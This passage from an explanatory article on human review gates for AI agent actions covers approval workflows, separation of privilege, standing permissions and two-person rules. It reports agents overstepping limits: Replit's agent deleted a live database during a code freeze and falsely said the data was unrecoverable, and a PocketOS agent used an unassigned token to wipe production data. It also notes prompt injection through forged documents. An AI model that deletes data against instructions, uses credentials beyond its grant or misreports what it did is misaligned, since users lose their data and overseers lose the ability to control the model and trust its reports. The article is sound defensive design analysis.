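# Human review gates on automated agent actions, and the errors that agent and reviewer share

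## What a review gate is and which errors it is meant to stop

A review gate is a point in an automated process where a prepared action cannot take effect until a human reviewer approves it. Organisations place these gates around AI agents, software that can take actions such as sending a payment, deleting a database or publishing code. In May 2026, six security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued joint guidance on adopting agents (CISA, 2026). According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, the agencies want human approval to stay in place for high-impact actions.

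### Agents and actions with outside effects

An AI agent is, broadly, an AI system that carries out a task by taking steps in software, such as running commands, sending messages or moving money. There is no single agreed definition, as Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, notes in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), but the common ones overlap a good deal. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes agents as software systems that contain one or more AI models, operate within an environment and take actions in it. The model is usually a large language model, which generates text. It acts by calling tools, which are connections to other software that let its output run a search, change a file or place an order.

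Many of those steps, such as reading an invoice or searching a supplier list, change nothing outside the agent. *Faramesh* (2026), a proposal for software that controls what agents may execute, distinguishes running a model, which produces information, from executing its output, which produces consequences. Actions with consequences include financial operations, changes to live computer infrastructure, software releases, the disclosure of protected information and the movement of physical devices, according to *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026). Disclosure is included even though it overwrites nothing, because nobody can call back a confidential file once an agent has emailed it to an outsider.

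Designers tend to let agents read without approval but require approval for some or all other actions. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computations, agents may inspect logs and documentation freely. At the middle of its three settings, they need the user's confirmation to submit any computation or to change anything outside the user's project directories. How easily someone can undo an action also matters. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which it can reschedule after an error, with one that emails people outside the organisation.

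### Preparing without releasing

Preparing an action means putting it together so that it is ready to run, and releasing it means letting it take effect. A prepared payment, for example, has a payee, an account number, an amount, a date and a reference, and needs only the instruction to send it.

*Human-in-the-loop patterns*, documentation from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes a review gate in working software. A developer marks certain tools as needing approval. When the agent's code calls one of them, the system records the call and its arguments (the values the agent has filled in) and pauses before the tool runs. If a person approves, the call executes and the code continues from there. In the documentation's expense claim example, the program waits up to seven days for an answer, then stops with an error that escalates the claim to a manager. Under *A Unified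 Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling AI systems inside companies, approval lets the operation continue, rejection ends it, and silence either ends it or leaves it on hold. The design's stated purpose is to separate the agent's ability to initiate an operation from the organisation's authority to approve it.

In an invented example of an ordinary arrangement, a company's agent prepares 10,000 supplier payments a month, and a clerk in the accounts department sees each one and releases or rejects it. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to a purchase order and fills in the payment. About 9,000 of the payments are routine, with a known supplier, the usual account and an amount in the usual range. The other 1,000 are unusual, for example because the supplier is new, has changed banks or has delivered only part of the order. Of the 10,000 payments, 190 are faulty.

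A faulty action is a prepared action that the reviewer should not release, whether because of a mistake, a misunderstanding or outside manipulation. IMDA describes all of these causes in agents, and each could arise in the accounts department. An agent may call the right tool with the wrong input. For example, it might prepare a second payment for an invoice that the supplier sent twice. It may misread what its user intended, and might prepare payment in full when the buyer meant to hold the money until replacement goods arrived. Or it may follow instructions that an attacker has planted in the material it reads (prompt injection), and might prepare a transfer to an account number from a forged letter. Each of these payments can be complete and correctly formatted. It is faulty because of a fact about the company's wishes or about the world, and that fact may not appear on the clerk's screen.

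### Gates, monitoring, audits and advice

"Human oversight" covers several arrangements besides the gate. A practical way to tell them apart is by what happens if the person does nothing.

A gate holds a payment until a reviewer approves it, whereas under monitoring the payment goes out unless someone stops it. Feng and colleagues describe the extreme case, a user who can read the agent's activity logs and has an emergency off-switch but no other control. That user has to notice the bad payment, decide that it is bad and act before the money moves. IMDA observes that agents' speed makes it hard for oversight to catch an unauthorised action before it does harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that this kind of supervision also requires a signal that distinguishes a bad action from an unusual one. The payments example shows how hard such a signal is to find. Even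 if all 190 faulty payments were among the 1,000 unusual ones, an alarm that sounded for every unusual payment would be false 810 times.

A gate gives the reviewer time to decide before the action happens, but it makes the agent wait. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys ways of involving people in an agent's security, and approval at run time is the only one of them that pauses the agent for a human decision. Some products let the reviewer only allow or deny an action, while others also let the reviewer edit it before approving, for example to correct the amount of a payment.

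A later audit looks for errors that have already taken effect. Accountants have long distinguished between preventing errors and detecting them. *Federal Internal Control Standards*, which the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) sets for federal agencies and revised in 2025, calls a control preventive if it is designed to avoid an unintended result before it occurs, and detective if it is designed to discover and correct one afterwards. It tells managers to consider preventive controls first. A review after payment can help recover an overpayment from a supplier with whom the company still does business, but it is less useful against a thief who has emptied the account. If an auditor checks only a random sample of 500 of the month's 10,000 payments, the sample will contain on average nine or ten of the 190 faulty ones. That is useful for estimating how often the agent goes wrong, but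 it leaves about 180 faulty payments undetected.

Audits suit actions that can be easily reversed. IMDA reports an example from Dayos, a Singapore firm that sells business automation and uses an agent to handle its own staff's IT requests. About 60% of the requests are low-risk and fully reversible, such as password resets. The agent handles these without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a cross-section every two weeks. Only the next 30%, such as repairs to failed connections between systems, go through a review gate. The agent writes up a diagnosis and a proposed fix, and nothing runs until a qualified engineer signs off. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

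Advice differs from all of these because the person performs the act. Bank of Singapore, in another of IMDA's cases, has an agent that reads customers' tax filings and property documents and drafts a memo on the source of their wealth. The bank's staff validate the memo and make the decisions themselves. At the lowest setting in *PegasusAI Studio*, the agent proposes changes and the user applies them. A person has the last word with both advice and a gate, but a clerk who acts on advice has to enter the account number and the amount, and so at least sees them, while a clerk at a gate can release a finished payment with one click. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Union's data protection supervisor, adds that advice can still become automation in practice. It says that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, organisations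 should treat the system as though it were deciding on its own.

Gates also vary in how much they cover. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build such systems, distinguishes approval from escalation. Under approval, a person signs off on every potentially consequential action before the agent takes it. Under escalation, the agent runs freely until a risk signal, such as sensitive data or low confidence, halts it and brings in a person. An escalation gate can stop only the faults that set off the signal. The invented company avoids that problem by sending every payment to the clerk, who therefore makes 10,000 decisions each month.

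### The reviewer's two errors

The clerk can go wrong by releasing a faulty payment or by rejecting a sound one. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats the overseer's job as a problem in signal detection, the psychological study of how people pick out a real signal from noise. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) takes the same view and describes the overseer as gathering cues until they add up to enough evidence to intervene. The clerk's errors then depend both on how well the clerk can tell faulty payments from sound ones and on how much evidence the clerk wants before objecting. A clerk who objects on slight suspicion will stop more faulty payments but also hold up more sound ones, which leads to late fees and annoyed suppliers. Better information or more expertise can reduce both kinds of error at once.

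The miss rate is the share of faulty actions sent for review that the reviewer releases. An escape is a faulty action that the agent prepared and the reviewer released. If the clerk releases 38 of the 190 faulty payments, the miss rate is 20% and there are 38 escapes that month.

Neither figure is visible in the number that a company can most easily collect, the approval rate, which is the share of all payments that the clerk releases. It mixes sound payments with faulty ones:

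approval rate = (sound payments released + faulty payments released) ÷ all payments

Four very different clerks could produce these results on the same month's work, which contains 9,810 sound payments and 190 faulty ones:

| Clerk | Faulty payments released | Sound payments rejected | Approval rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 0 | 0 | 98.1% | 0% |
| Catches half the faults | 95 | 95 | 98.1% | 50% |
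| Rejects only sound payments | 190 | 190 | 98.1% | 100% |
| Releases everything unread | 190 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The first three clerks have the same approval rate although their miss rates run from zero to 100%. The fourth clerk's approval rate differs by less than two percentage points, and the manager would need to know how many payments were faulty to see that anything was wrong. If the agent improved and prepared only 20 faulty payments a month, a flawless clerk would approve 99.8%. IMDA suggests that organisations track how often reviewers reject or modify an agent's actions, and warns that a low rate "may signal" rubber-stamping. The caution is right, because a low rate may equally mean that the agent is good. IMDA also proposes tracking response times, which helps identify the clerk who reads nothing but not one who reads carefully and looks for the wrong things. To learn the miss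 rate, the company has to find out which payments were faulty without relying on the clerk's decisions, for example from a later audit or a supplier's complaint.

### What the person is supposed to add

A company could use a second program as the reviewer, and for some faults it should. For example, GAO lists unique invoice numbers among the ways to prevent duplicate payments, and a computer compares numbers more reliably than a clerk does. The argument for a human reviewer does not depend on checks like this one.

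One of them is knowledge of what the company wanted. The clerk may remember that the buyer is in dispute with a supplier, or know that the firm on the invoice closed last year, when nobody has written either fact where the agent could read it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses the term "tracking" for the general requirement that a system's behaviour should respond to human reasons, and "tracing" for the requirement that an outcome should lead back to a person who understood the system and could influence it. The clerk is also supposed to be that person and answer for the payment. IMDA holds that organisations, and the people who oversee agents for them, remain accountable for what the agents do.

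The clerk also has the authority to commit the company's money, which the company has not given to the agent. Under the GAO standards, only people acting within the scope of their authority may authorise a transaction. The clerk's authority must include the power to refuse. The EDPS points out that operators may hesitate to overrule a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

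These contributions do not always occur together. A clerk who releases all 10,000 payments unread has still supplied valid authority and a name for the file, which may satisfy an auditor who looks only for a signature. But the clerk has stopped none of the 190 faulty payments. Stopping a faulty payment depends on what the clerk knows and whether the clerk applies it to that payment.

Most people who install a gate expect that to happen. One reason Cloudflare gives for human review is that it "catches errors AI might miss". The agent gets 1.9% of payments wrong, so if the clerk misses one faulty payment in ten, only 0.19% of payments, or 19 a month, are escapes. Banks have long relied on similar reasoning in maker-checker procedures, in which one employee enters a transaction and another approves it. But the calculation holds only if the clerk also misses just one in ten of this agent's faults.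 The clerk's rate may come from catching colleagues' typing errors, and the agent may make few of those. If most of the agent's faulty payments would look right to the clerk too, there are more than 19 escapes a month, and there could be as many as 190.

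## How the power to prepare is separated from the power to release

The clerk can stop a faulty payment only if the agent cannot send it without the clerk. That depends on who holds the credentials, meaning the passwords, keys or tokens that let a person or program carry out an action. If the agent's own credentials are enough to move the money, the agent can bypass the approval screen.

### One payment through a well-built gate

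Suppose the agent has matched an invoice for machine parts to a purchase order and prepares a payment of $18,400. Its account in the payment system can read invoices and create drafts but cannot send money. A separate program, the approval application, has the right to send and uses it only when the clerk approves. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing division, AWS, describes one way to build this. The workflow pauses and issues a token, a string that identifies the waiting task. The approval application receives the token, shows the clerk the decision to be made and passes the answer back. The application holds the credentials that restart the workflow, so the clerk never handles them, and in a sound design the agent doesn't either.

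Staging means storing a prepared action, ready to run, where the agent can no longer change it while it waits for review. In Cloudflare's system, once the reviewer approves the recorded call, the agent's code runs again under the same identifier. Steps that finished before the pause return their logged results instead of running again, and then the approved call runs without the agent rewriting it.

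The clerk should see the stored values rather than the agent's description of them, because the description can leave out the one value that is wrong.

The approval then has to apply to that content and nothing else. A common technique is a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a record in such a way that, for practical purposes, any change to the record produces a different string. The system computes the hash H of the payment that the clerk sees and stores it with the approval. Just before sending, it computes the hash again and goes ahead only if

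H(payment about to go out) = H(payment approved)

If one digit of the account number has changed, the strings differ and the payment stops.

This comparison cannot detect changes in circumstances since the review. An order to delete everything in a folder can be the same on Thursday as it was on Monday, even if a colleague added files on Wednesday. Designers can reduce the problem by writing the action out in full before review, as a list of named files or a fixed sum, and by repeating some checks at release. For the $18,400 payment, the system would check that nobody had paid the invoice since the review.

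Time limits help for the same reason. One limit governs how long a request may wait for an answer. Cloudflare's sample code sends a reminder after four hours and escalates to a manager after 24. AWS advises that a request that times out should go to another reviewer or default to a safe outcome, usually blocking the action. A separate limit should govern how long the clerk's approval stays valid. Each approval should also cover only one execution, so that a retry after a network fault does not pay the supplier twice.

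### The principles behind the design

The rule that silence means no is much older than AI agents. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight principles for controlling access to computer systems. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is that a system should refuse access unless it has a reason to grant it. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that flaws in the mechanism are then easier to notice, because wrongly blocking something soon leads to a complaint. For example, a supplier will call if a payment stays unsent because the clerk is on holiday. A flawed list of permissions tends to fail in this way, whereas a flawed list of prohibitions tends to allow something it should block, which may go unnoticed.

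"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" calls the two-key rule separation of privilege. Where feasible, a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different people, programs or organisations can hold the keys. Once the keys are held separately, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what the lock protects. In an accounts department where an agent drafts payments and a clerk releases them, each holds one key. This protection fails if a single deception, such as a forged letter, convinces both the agent and the clerk.

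Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the rights the job requires. The agent's job is to draft payments, so it has no right to send them or to edit the list of suppliers' bank details. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object, including during recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder offered these principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one may still be sound, but it deserves a closer look.

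David Clark and David Wilson brought the accountant's version of the idea into computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). Military systems, they argued, mainly guard secrets, while businesses worry more about fraud and error in their records. Under their model, users may change important data only through certified procedures that keep the records consistent, as double-entry bookkeeping does. The model also requires separation of duty, which means that different people must carry out the different steps of a transaction. The system enforces this with a list of triples, each naming a user, a procedure and the data on which that user may run it, and it refuses anything that is not on the list. For the invented company, the list might begin like this:

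| Party | Procedure | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Read | Invoices, purchase orders, supplier list |
| Agent | Draft a payment | Payment queue |
| Clerk | Release or reject a payment | Payment queue |
| Supplier records team | Change bank details | Supplier list |
| Administrator | Edit permissions | This list |

An auditor can check the separation by reading the table, where no party has both a row for drafting and a row for releasing. Clark and Wilson also held that whoever certifies a procedure must have no right to run it, so the administrator, who decides who may release payments, cannot release them.

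"A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies" (Clark and Wilson, 1987) recommends separating duties because a computer cannot check directly whether its records match the world. In its example, one person authorises a purchase, another records the delivery, another records the invoice and another authorises payment. The books can balance for goods that never arrived only if several of these people collude. This works because each person has seen something different, such as the order or the crates at the loading dock. A review gate can lose this advantage even when the agent prepares the payment and a person has to release it. The agent reads the order, the delivery note and the invoice, and the person may see only what the agent has put together from them.

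### Which actions go to the gate

Sending every step to a person would wear out that person's attention, so designers have to choose which steps need review. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, sort actions by how easily someone can undo them and how much damage they could do, and describe an approval gate as a series of filters. Prohibitions come first and override everything else. Standing rules then let low-risk actions through. Anything that neither set of rules covers, including an action nobody thought to classify, goes to a person, as the principle of fail-safe defaults would require.

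AWS suggests a baseline in which agents can read without approval, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, possibly from several reviewers. It also suggests considering circumstances such as an unusual time of day or a sudden burst of requests.

A command's name does not always show whether it reaches outsiders. Uploading code to the team's private store is routine, but the same command leaks the code if the store is public. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated check in Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent, looks up the destination before such a command runs.

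Any person or system that sorts the actions becomes part of the gate. AWS warns against leaving the sorting to a language model that has read the untrusted material behind an action's request, because that material could cause the model to classify a risky action as safe. It recommends that fixed rules make the final decision. Otherwise a forged letter could cause the agent to prepare a faulty payment and also cause the payment to skip the clerk's review.

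Actions with no outside effect can run without approval inside a sandbox, a closed-off work area whose contents the agent may change freely. A coding agent can edit and test copies of files there and ask for approval only when it needs something outside the sandbox. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's report that this arrangement cut the number of approval requests in Claude Code by 84%. The arrangement is safe only if the sandbox's boundary is in the right place. If a company's live database is inside the sandbox, the agent can delete it without approval.

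Reviewing fewer actions also changes what the gate's miss rate measures. If the invented company sent the clerk only the 1,000 unusual payments, the clerk could spend ten times as long on each. But a faulty payment among the 9,000 routine ones would go out without review and would not count towards the clerk's miss rate.

### What people approve, and how much at a time

*Reframing LLM Agent Security* examined the public documentation of 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 of them ask a person for approval at run time. These products differ in what needs approval, how much one decision covers (its grain), what triggers the request, and which answers the person can give.

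| Design choice | Forms in the survey | Equivalents for supplier payments |
|---|---|---|
| What the person approves | A command, a batch, a plan, a change to a file, or wider access for the agent | A payment, a day's payment run, a plan for clearing overdue invoices, a change to the supplier list, or access to another bank account |
| Grain | One command, one use of a tool, one plan, a whole session, or finer where risk is higher | One payment, one payment run, a whole month, or single payments only above a set sum |
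| Trigger | Every action, a step outside the sandbox, a high risk estimate, a match with a dangerous pattern, a user's rule, or low confidence on the agent's part | Every payment, a new payee, a changed account number, or an invoice that the agent could not match |
| Options | Allow or deny, allow and remember, edit first, comment, or graded levels of permission | Release or reject, release and stop asking about this supplier, correct the amount, or send back with a note |

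Most products ask the reviewer to approve single commands. This makes it easy to tie the approval to what runs, because the reviewer sees the exact text, but one line of code may not reveal much about its purpose. A plan is easier to understand but harder to tie to what runs, because the agent fills in the details after the reviewer has approved the outline, and those details may contain the fault. The coding agent Devin deals with this by asking for approval twice, once for the plan and once for the finished change to the code.

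The separation also depends on which responses the reviewer can give. If the clerk edits the payment from $18,400 to $14,800, the clerk has both prepared and released the new figure, and nobody has checked it. Under strict separation of duty, the corrected payment would go to somebody else. The most common production design in the survey lets the reviewer allow or deny a request and have the answer remembered, so that the reviewer does not see the same kind of request again.

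Microsoft's agent framework supports triggering human review when the agent's confidence is low, but this misses mistakes the agent shows no doubt about. The survey found no product that relied on a model to judge whether actions matched the user's intent, but that finding is already out of date. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check of this kind the default for individual and team subscribers to Claude Code, replacing most approval requests.

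### An instruction that nothing enforces

Some arrangements look like gates but lack the separation of powers. The simplest is an instruction to the agent not to act without permission.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change, and according to SaaStr had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent, when questioned, produced text acknowledging that it had broken an instruction not to proceed without human approval. Such text is weak evidence of why the agent acted, but nobody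 disputes that it deleted the database.

The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation. The agent had direct access to the production database, and Replit at that time used one database for preview, testing and live operation, as heise online's *Artificial intelligence* explains. An instruction can reduce the number of faulty actions by making an agent less likely to attempt them, but the agent can still complete those it attempts. Lemkin tried to impose another freeze on 20 July, and the agent broke it within seconds, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

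A well-built gate would have turned the same command into a request to delete more than 2,400 named records, which Lemkin would presumably have refused. The agent also falsely told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin restored it with the rollback function. Designers use reversibility to decide which actions need approval, so a system that relied on the agent to report what was reversible would have made that decision using false information.

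Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced changes within days, including separate databases for development and live use. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and can read only a copy of it. The agent can change the structure of the development database, but those changes reach the live database only when the user publishes the app. Replit then flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a converted copy and waits for approval.

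This is a real gate, but it relies on what the user notices. The documentation warns users to confirm when they have renamed a table or column, because otherwise publishing will drop the data in it. Replit markets its service to people who do not write code, and some of them may not understand what they are being asked to confirm.

Replit's old arrangement was not unusual. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* counts 14 policy layers (places where people can write rules for an agent) in production systems, and finds that 5 of them depend on the model to follow the rules. In those 5, the user writes the rules in ordinary language, the product adds them to the text the model reads, and no other software enforces them.

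### An agent with its user's permissions

Many agents run under the account of the person who started them. This is convenient because the agent can do whatever the task needs, but it also gives the agent that person's right to release actions. If the agent in the accounts department worked under the clerk's login, it could release what it had prepared.

A disputed incident at Amazon shows the danger. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused an interruption at AWS the previous December. Its sources said that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervention and that it responded by deleting and recreating the environment it was working on, according to PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*. The AI Incident Database says the outage lasted 13 hours. Amazon rejected this account, telling The Stack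 that the event was extremely limited, that Kiro requests authorisation by default, and that the engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected". It attributed the incident to access control, not AI autonomy. TechTarget notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

That distinction matters less for the design of gates than Amazon suggests, because a review gate is itself a form of access control. According to the catalogue, Kiro inherited the engineer's access, and Amazon's explanation suggests the same. If so, Kiro's default request for authorisation was a setting in the tool, while its power to change the live system came from the engineer's role. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, although The Stack notes that the company did not specify who counts as a peer.

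A case from April 2026 is better documented, though the credential in it was not an engineer's own role. A coding agent working in a test environment for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, took nine seconds to delete the company's live database and the backups stored alongside it. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* gives the account of the founder, Jer Crane, who said the agent hit a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The agent used a token that had a limited purpose but carried broad rights, according to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*. Nobody had given the agent this token for the task; it was stored elsewhere in the system.

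Least privilege has to cover every credential an agent can reach, including those nobody intended it to use. The safety rules in the agent's instructions made no difference. Crane wrote that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing" in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*.

Railway's part in the incident also shows why complete mediation matters. Its original safeguard covered only the route that people normally take. Someone who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to cancel, but a deletion made through Railway's programming interface took effect immediately. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour period to deletions made through the programming interface.

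### Harmless steps with a harmful result

Reviewing each action separately can let through a series of actions that seem acceptable individually but produce an unacceptable result together. Suppose a company's agent both maintains the supplier list and drafts payments. The agent misreads a letter and files one supplier's new bank details under another supplier with a similar name. The company considers changes to the list minor, so this one needs no approval. A week later, the agent drafts a payment to the second supplier. The clerk checks the account number against the list, sees that they match, and releases the money to the wrong firm.

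The clerk checked the payment properly, but against a record the agent had already corrupted. Clark and Wilson's triples would have prevented this failure, because a designer can use them to assign the list and the payments to different parties. But the designer must foresee which steps are dangerous together, and a general-purpose agent can combine steps in more ways than a designer can enumerate.

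Huang and Zhou therefore recommend containment as well as approval, with nested limits on the files the agent can touch, its network connections, the rate of its requests and its total budget. A daily ceiling on payments to new accounts would cap the loss even if every step had looked harmless. Another partial remedy is to show the reviewer where the values came from. If the screen had shown that the agent itself changed the account number a week earlier, the clerk would have had a reason to call the supplier.

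### Permission given in advance

A standing permission approves a whole class of future actions at once, which is sometimes harmless. For example, a manager who authorises the monthly rent of $4,000 to the landlord's account until December knows the payee, the amount and the number of payments, and has in effect approved each one early. But a manager who allows any payment to any supplier cannot know what the rule will release. As a rough test, a standing permission hands the power of release to the agent if the person who grants it could not foresee the actions it will cover.

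AWS accepts standing permissions for routine operations if each permission is tied to a specific command, resource or form of input, the riskiest operations are excluded or must be reconfirmed regularly, and someone can review and revoke the permissions. It warns that permissions without such limits effectively remove human oversight from a whole class of operations. Saltzer and Schroeder were already wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier authority check, because the authority may have changed since then.

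Anthropic's figures suggest that broad permissions are normal among people who use coding agents. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command outright and that another 43% had rules "essentially equivalent in practice". These rules allow a programming language such as Python, which will run whatever code the agent writes.

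If all three percentages are shares of the same group, as the wording suggests, then very few users had written only narrow rules, and 48 of the 49.5 percentage points represent users whose rules allowed almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions also began in a mode that skips all permission checks.

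Anthropic published these numbers to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that the old gate worked badly. It is also unclear from the figures how many of these users worked inside a sandbox, where a broad rule does much less harm. Still, the figures describe settings that people chose, probably because Claude Code could ask a developer for dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. Psychological acceptability, another principle on Saltzer and Schroeder's list, applies here. It requires a protection to be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly.

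Permissions of this kind also tend to accumulate. In most of the products covered in *Reframing LLM Agent Security*, each "always allow" widens what the agent may do, and only two products support narrowing it again. None shows the user how much the permissions have grown during a session. Claude Code's automated mode now suspends any rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code and keeps the narrower ones, but the broad rules remain in the settings file and apply again when the user switches to another mode.

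## What two-person rules and maker-checker procedures contribute

Organisations split dangerous or valuable acts between two people long before they had AI agents to supervise. Missile crews, keepers of cryptographic keys, banks and software teams do this in different ways, and designers of review gates have borrowed from all of them. These arrangements make it hard for one person to act alone, but they protect much less against a mistake that both people make.

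### Two officers, two keys and one order

The best-known two-person rule governs American nuclear weapons. Two officers staff a launch control centre for Minuteman missiles. When a launch order arrives, they compare its code with one in a sealed envelope, kept in a safe with two locks. Each officer can open only one lock. If the codes match, the officers insert separate launch keys and turn them together. At Delta One, a former launch centre in South Dakota, the switches were 12 feet apart so that one person could not turn both keys, according to the National Park Service, which now runs the site. A launch also needed a second "vote" from another launch centre or an airborne command post.

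The separation has to continue when shifts change. In a National Park Service account of a crew's working day, the outgoing officers' locks came off the safe and the officers inventoried the documents and launch keys. A similar inventory might have found the forgotten token that the PocketOS agent used to delete a live database.

According to a 2013 U.S. Air Force instruction, the two-person concept was meant to ensure that a lone individual could not perform "an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" on a nuclear weapon, so the rule covers mistakes as well as sabotage. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) has since replaced that instruction, but the idea remains. Under a separate U.S. Air Force safety rule, both people must be able to detect incorrect or unauthorised procedures in the task, so someone who is present but doesn't understand the work doesn't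 count.

The president can order a launch alone, and the officers check only that the order is authentic, not whether it is right. Major Harold Hering of the US Air Force asked how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president, and the Air Force discharged him. If a president gave the order because of a false warning, the codes would match in every launch centre, and each crew could follow its procedure perfectly while carrying out the same mistake.

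### Splitting a cryptographic key

A cryptographic key is a secret number that lets its holder read protected messages or sign transactions. American rules for handling military cryptographic keys resemble the missile procedure. Two authorised people must be present whenever anyone handles the keys, their container has two combination locks, and nobody may know both combinations.

With a digital key, an organisation can divide the number itself. Suppose the key is 7391. The system draws a random number, say 4826, for the first holder and gives the second holder the difference, 2565. The two shares add up to the key:

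4826 + 2565 = 7391

If a sum passes 9999, the system drops the extra digit. A person with only one share therefore learns nothing, because every key from 0000 to 9999 is still possible. Splitting the number into 73 and 91 would be much weaker, since either holder could find the rest in at most 100 guesses instead of 10,000. Real keys are far longer, but the same reasoning applies.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a more flexible method in 1979. In its simplest form, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder receives a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but a single point is consistent with every possible key. A company can give points to five people and require only two of them, so it can still recover the key if one holder is ill. AWS similarly lets a customer name a team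 of approvers and set how many must agree before a protected operation runs.

Splitting a key stops one holder from stealing or misusing it, but it doesn't check whether the key is being used correctly. Once two holders have combined their shares to sign a payment, the key will sign it even if the account is wrong.

### Maker-checker and code review

In a bank's maker-checker procedure, the maker enters a transaction, which waits in a queue. The checker compares it with the customer's instruction and either authorises it or sends it back. The software rejects the maker's login for the second step. Some banks add a third person for large or unusual payments, and some systems require the checker to retype important values rather than only read them. Hospitals use a similar second check for certain drugs.

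Software teams often set their systems to block new code from the main version of a program until someone other than the code's author approves it. The reviewer sees which lines the change would add and remove. Many teams also cancel the approval if the author edits the code afterwards, for the same reason that a payment gate compares hashes before sending.

Coding agents make it less clear who counts as the second person. If a developer asks an agent for a change and then approves the result, two accounts have taken part but only one person. The developer may still catch the agent's coding errors, but if the request itself was wrong, nobody else has looked at it.

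### Acting together and checking afterwards

The four regimes place the second person at different points in the work:

| Regime | How two people take part | What the second person sees | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launch | Both act at the same moment | The same order and codes as the first | An officer who launches without authority |
| Split key | Both contribute a share | Their own share, and perhaps the purpose | A holder who steals or misuses the key |
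| Maker-checker | One enters, the other approves later | The finished entry, ideally with the customer's instruction | An employee who commits fraud or mistypes a value |
| Code review | One writes, the other approves later | The lines that would change | A programmer who makes a coding mistake or inserts malicious code |

Missile officers are equals with the same training who act simultaneously, and each watches the other perform the whole procedure. This is a strong defence against a lone wrongdoer, who cannot act unseen. It also helps with slips, since one officer can notice that the other has skipped a step. But both officers depend on the same order, and the procedure gives neither of them independent information about the world.

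In a bank, the checker reviews a payment after the maker has entered it. This is easier to staff than having two people work together, and the checker can look at the payment afresh. If the maker typed $81,400 instead of $18,400, a checker who compares the form with the customer's instruction will usually notice, but one who looks only at the form will see an ordinary payment. Review gates are almost always sequential in this way, with the agent as maker, so they depend heavily on what the reviewer can consult besides the agent's work.

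### Independence of interest and independence of error

Two people have independence of interest if neither is likely to join the other in wrongdoing. They have independence of error if one person's mistake does not make the other more likely to make it too. A procedure can have either without the other. Two brothers who count a till separately may make independent counting errors, but they could agree to steal from it. Two strangers from rival firms have little reason to steal together, but if both learned the job from the same faulty manual, they will make the same mistakes.

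The difference arises because an embezzler has to recruit an accomplice, while a mistaken maker does not. Each person the embezzler approaches might refuse and report the attempt to the police. A checker can approve a mistake honestly, simply by sharing the maker's belief or accepting the maker's explanation.

Organisations also use different measures to keep the maker's and checker's interests independent than to keep their errors independent. A bank can separate their interests by giving them different managers, rotating their duties and forbidding relatives to work as a pair. These measures don't help if both employees misunderstand the software. For their errors to be independent, the bank needs the checker to use different information or a different method from the maker.

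A maker who transposes two digits does not cause the checker to misread the invoice, so an honest checker who has the invoice has a good chance of finding the error. The checker is less likely to catch an error that comes from a mistaken belief about how something works, because colleagues learn such beliefs from each other and the checker may share it.

### The Revlon payment

Citibank made an error of that kind in August 2020. As administrator of a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, the bank passed Revlon's payments on to the lenders. Most of the facts were undisputed, and the appeals court in *Citibank, N.A. v. Brigade Capital Mgmt., LP* (2022) took its account of them almost word for word from the trial judge, Jesse Furman.

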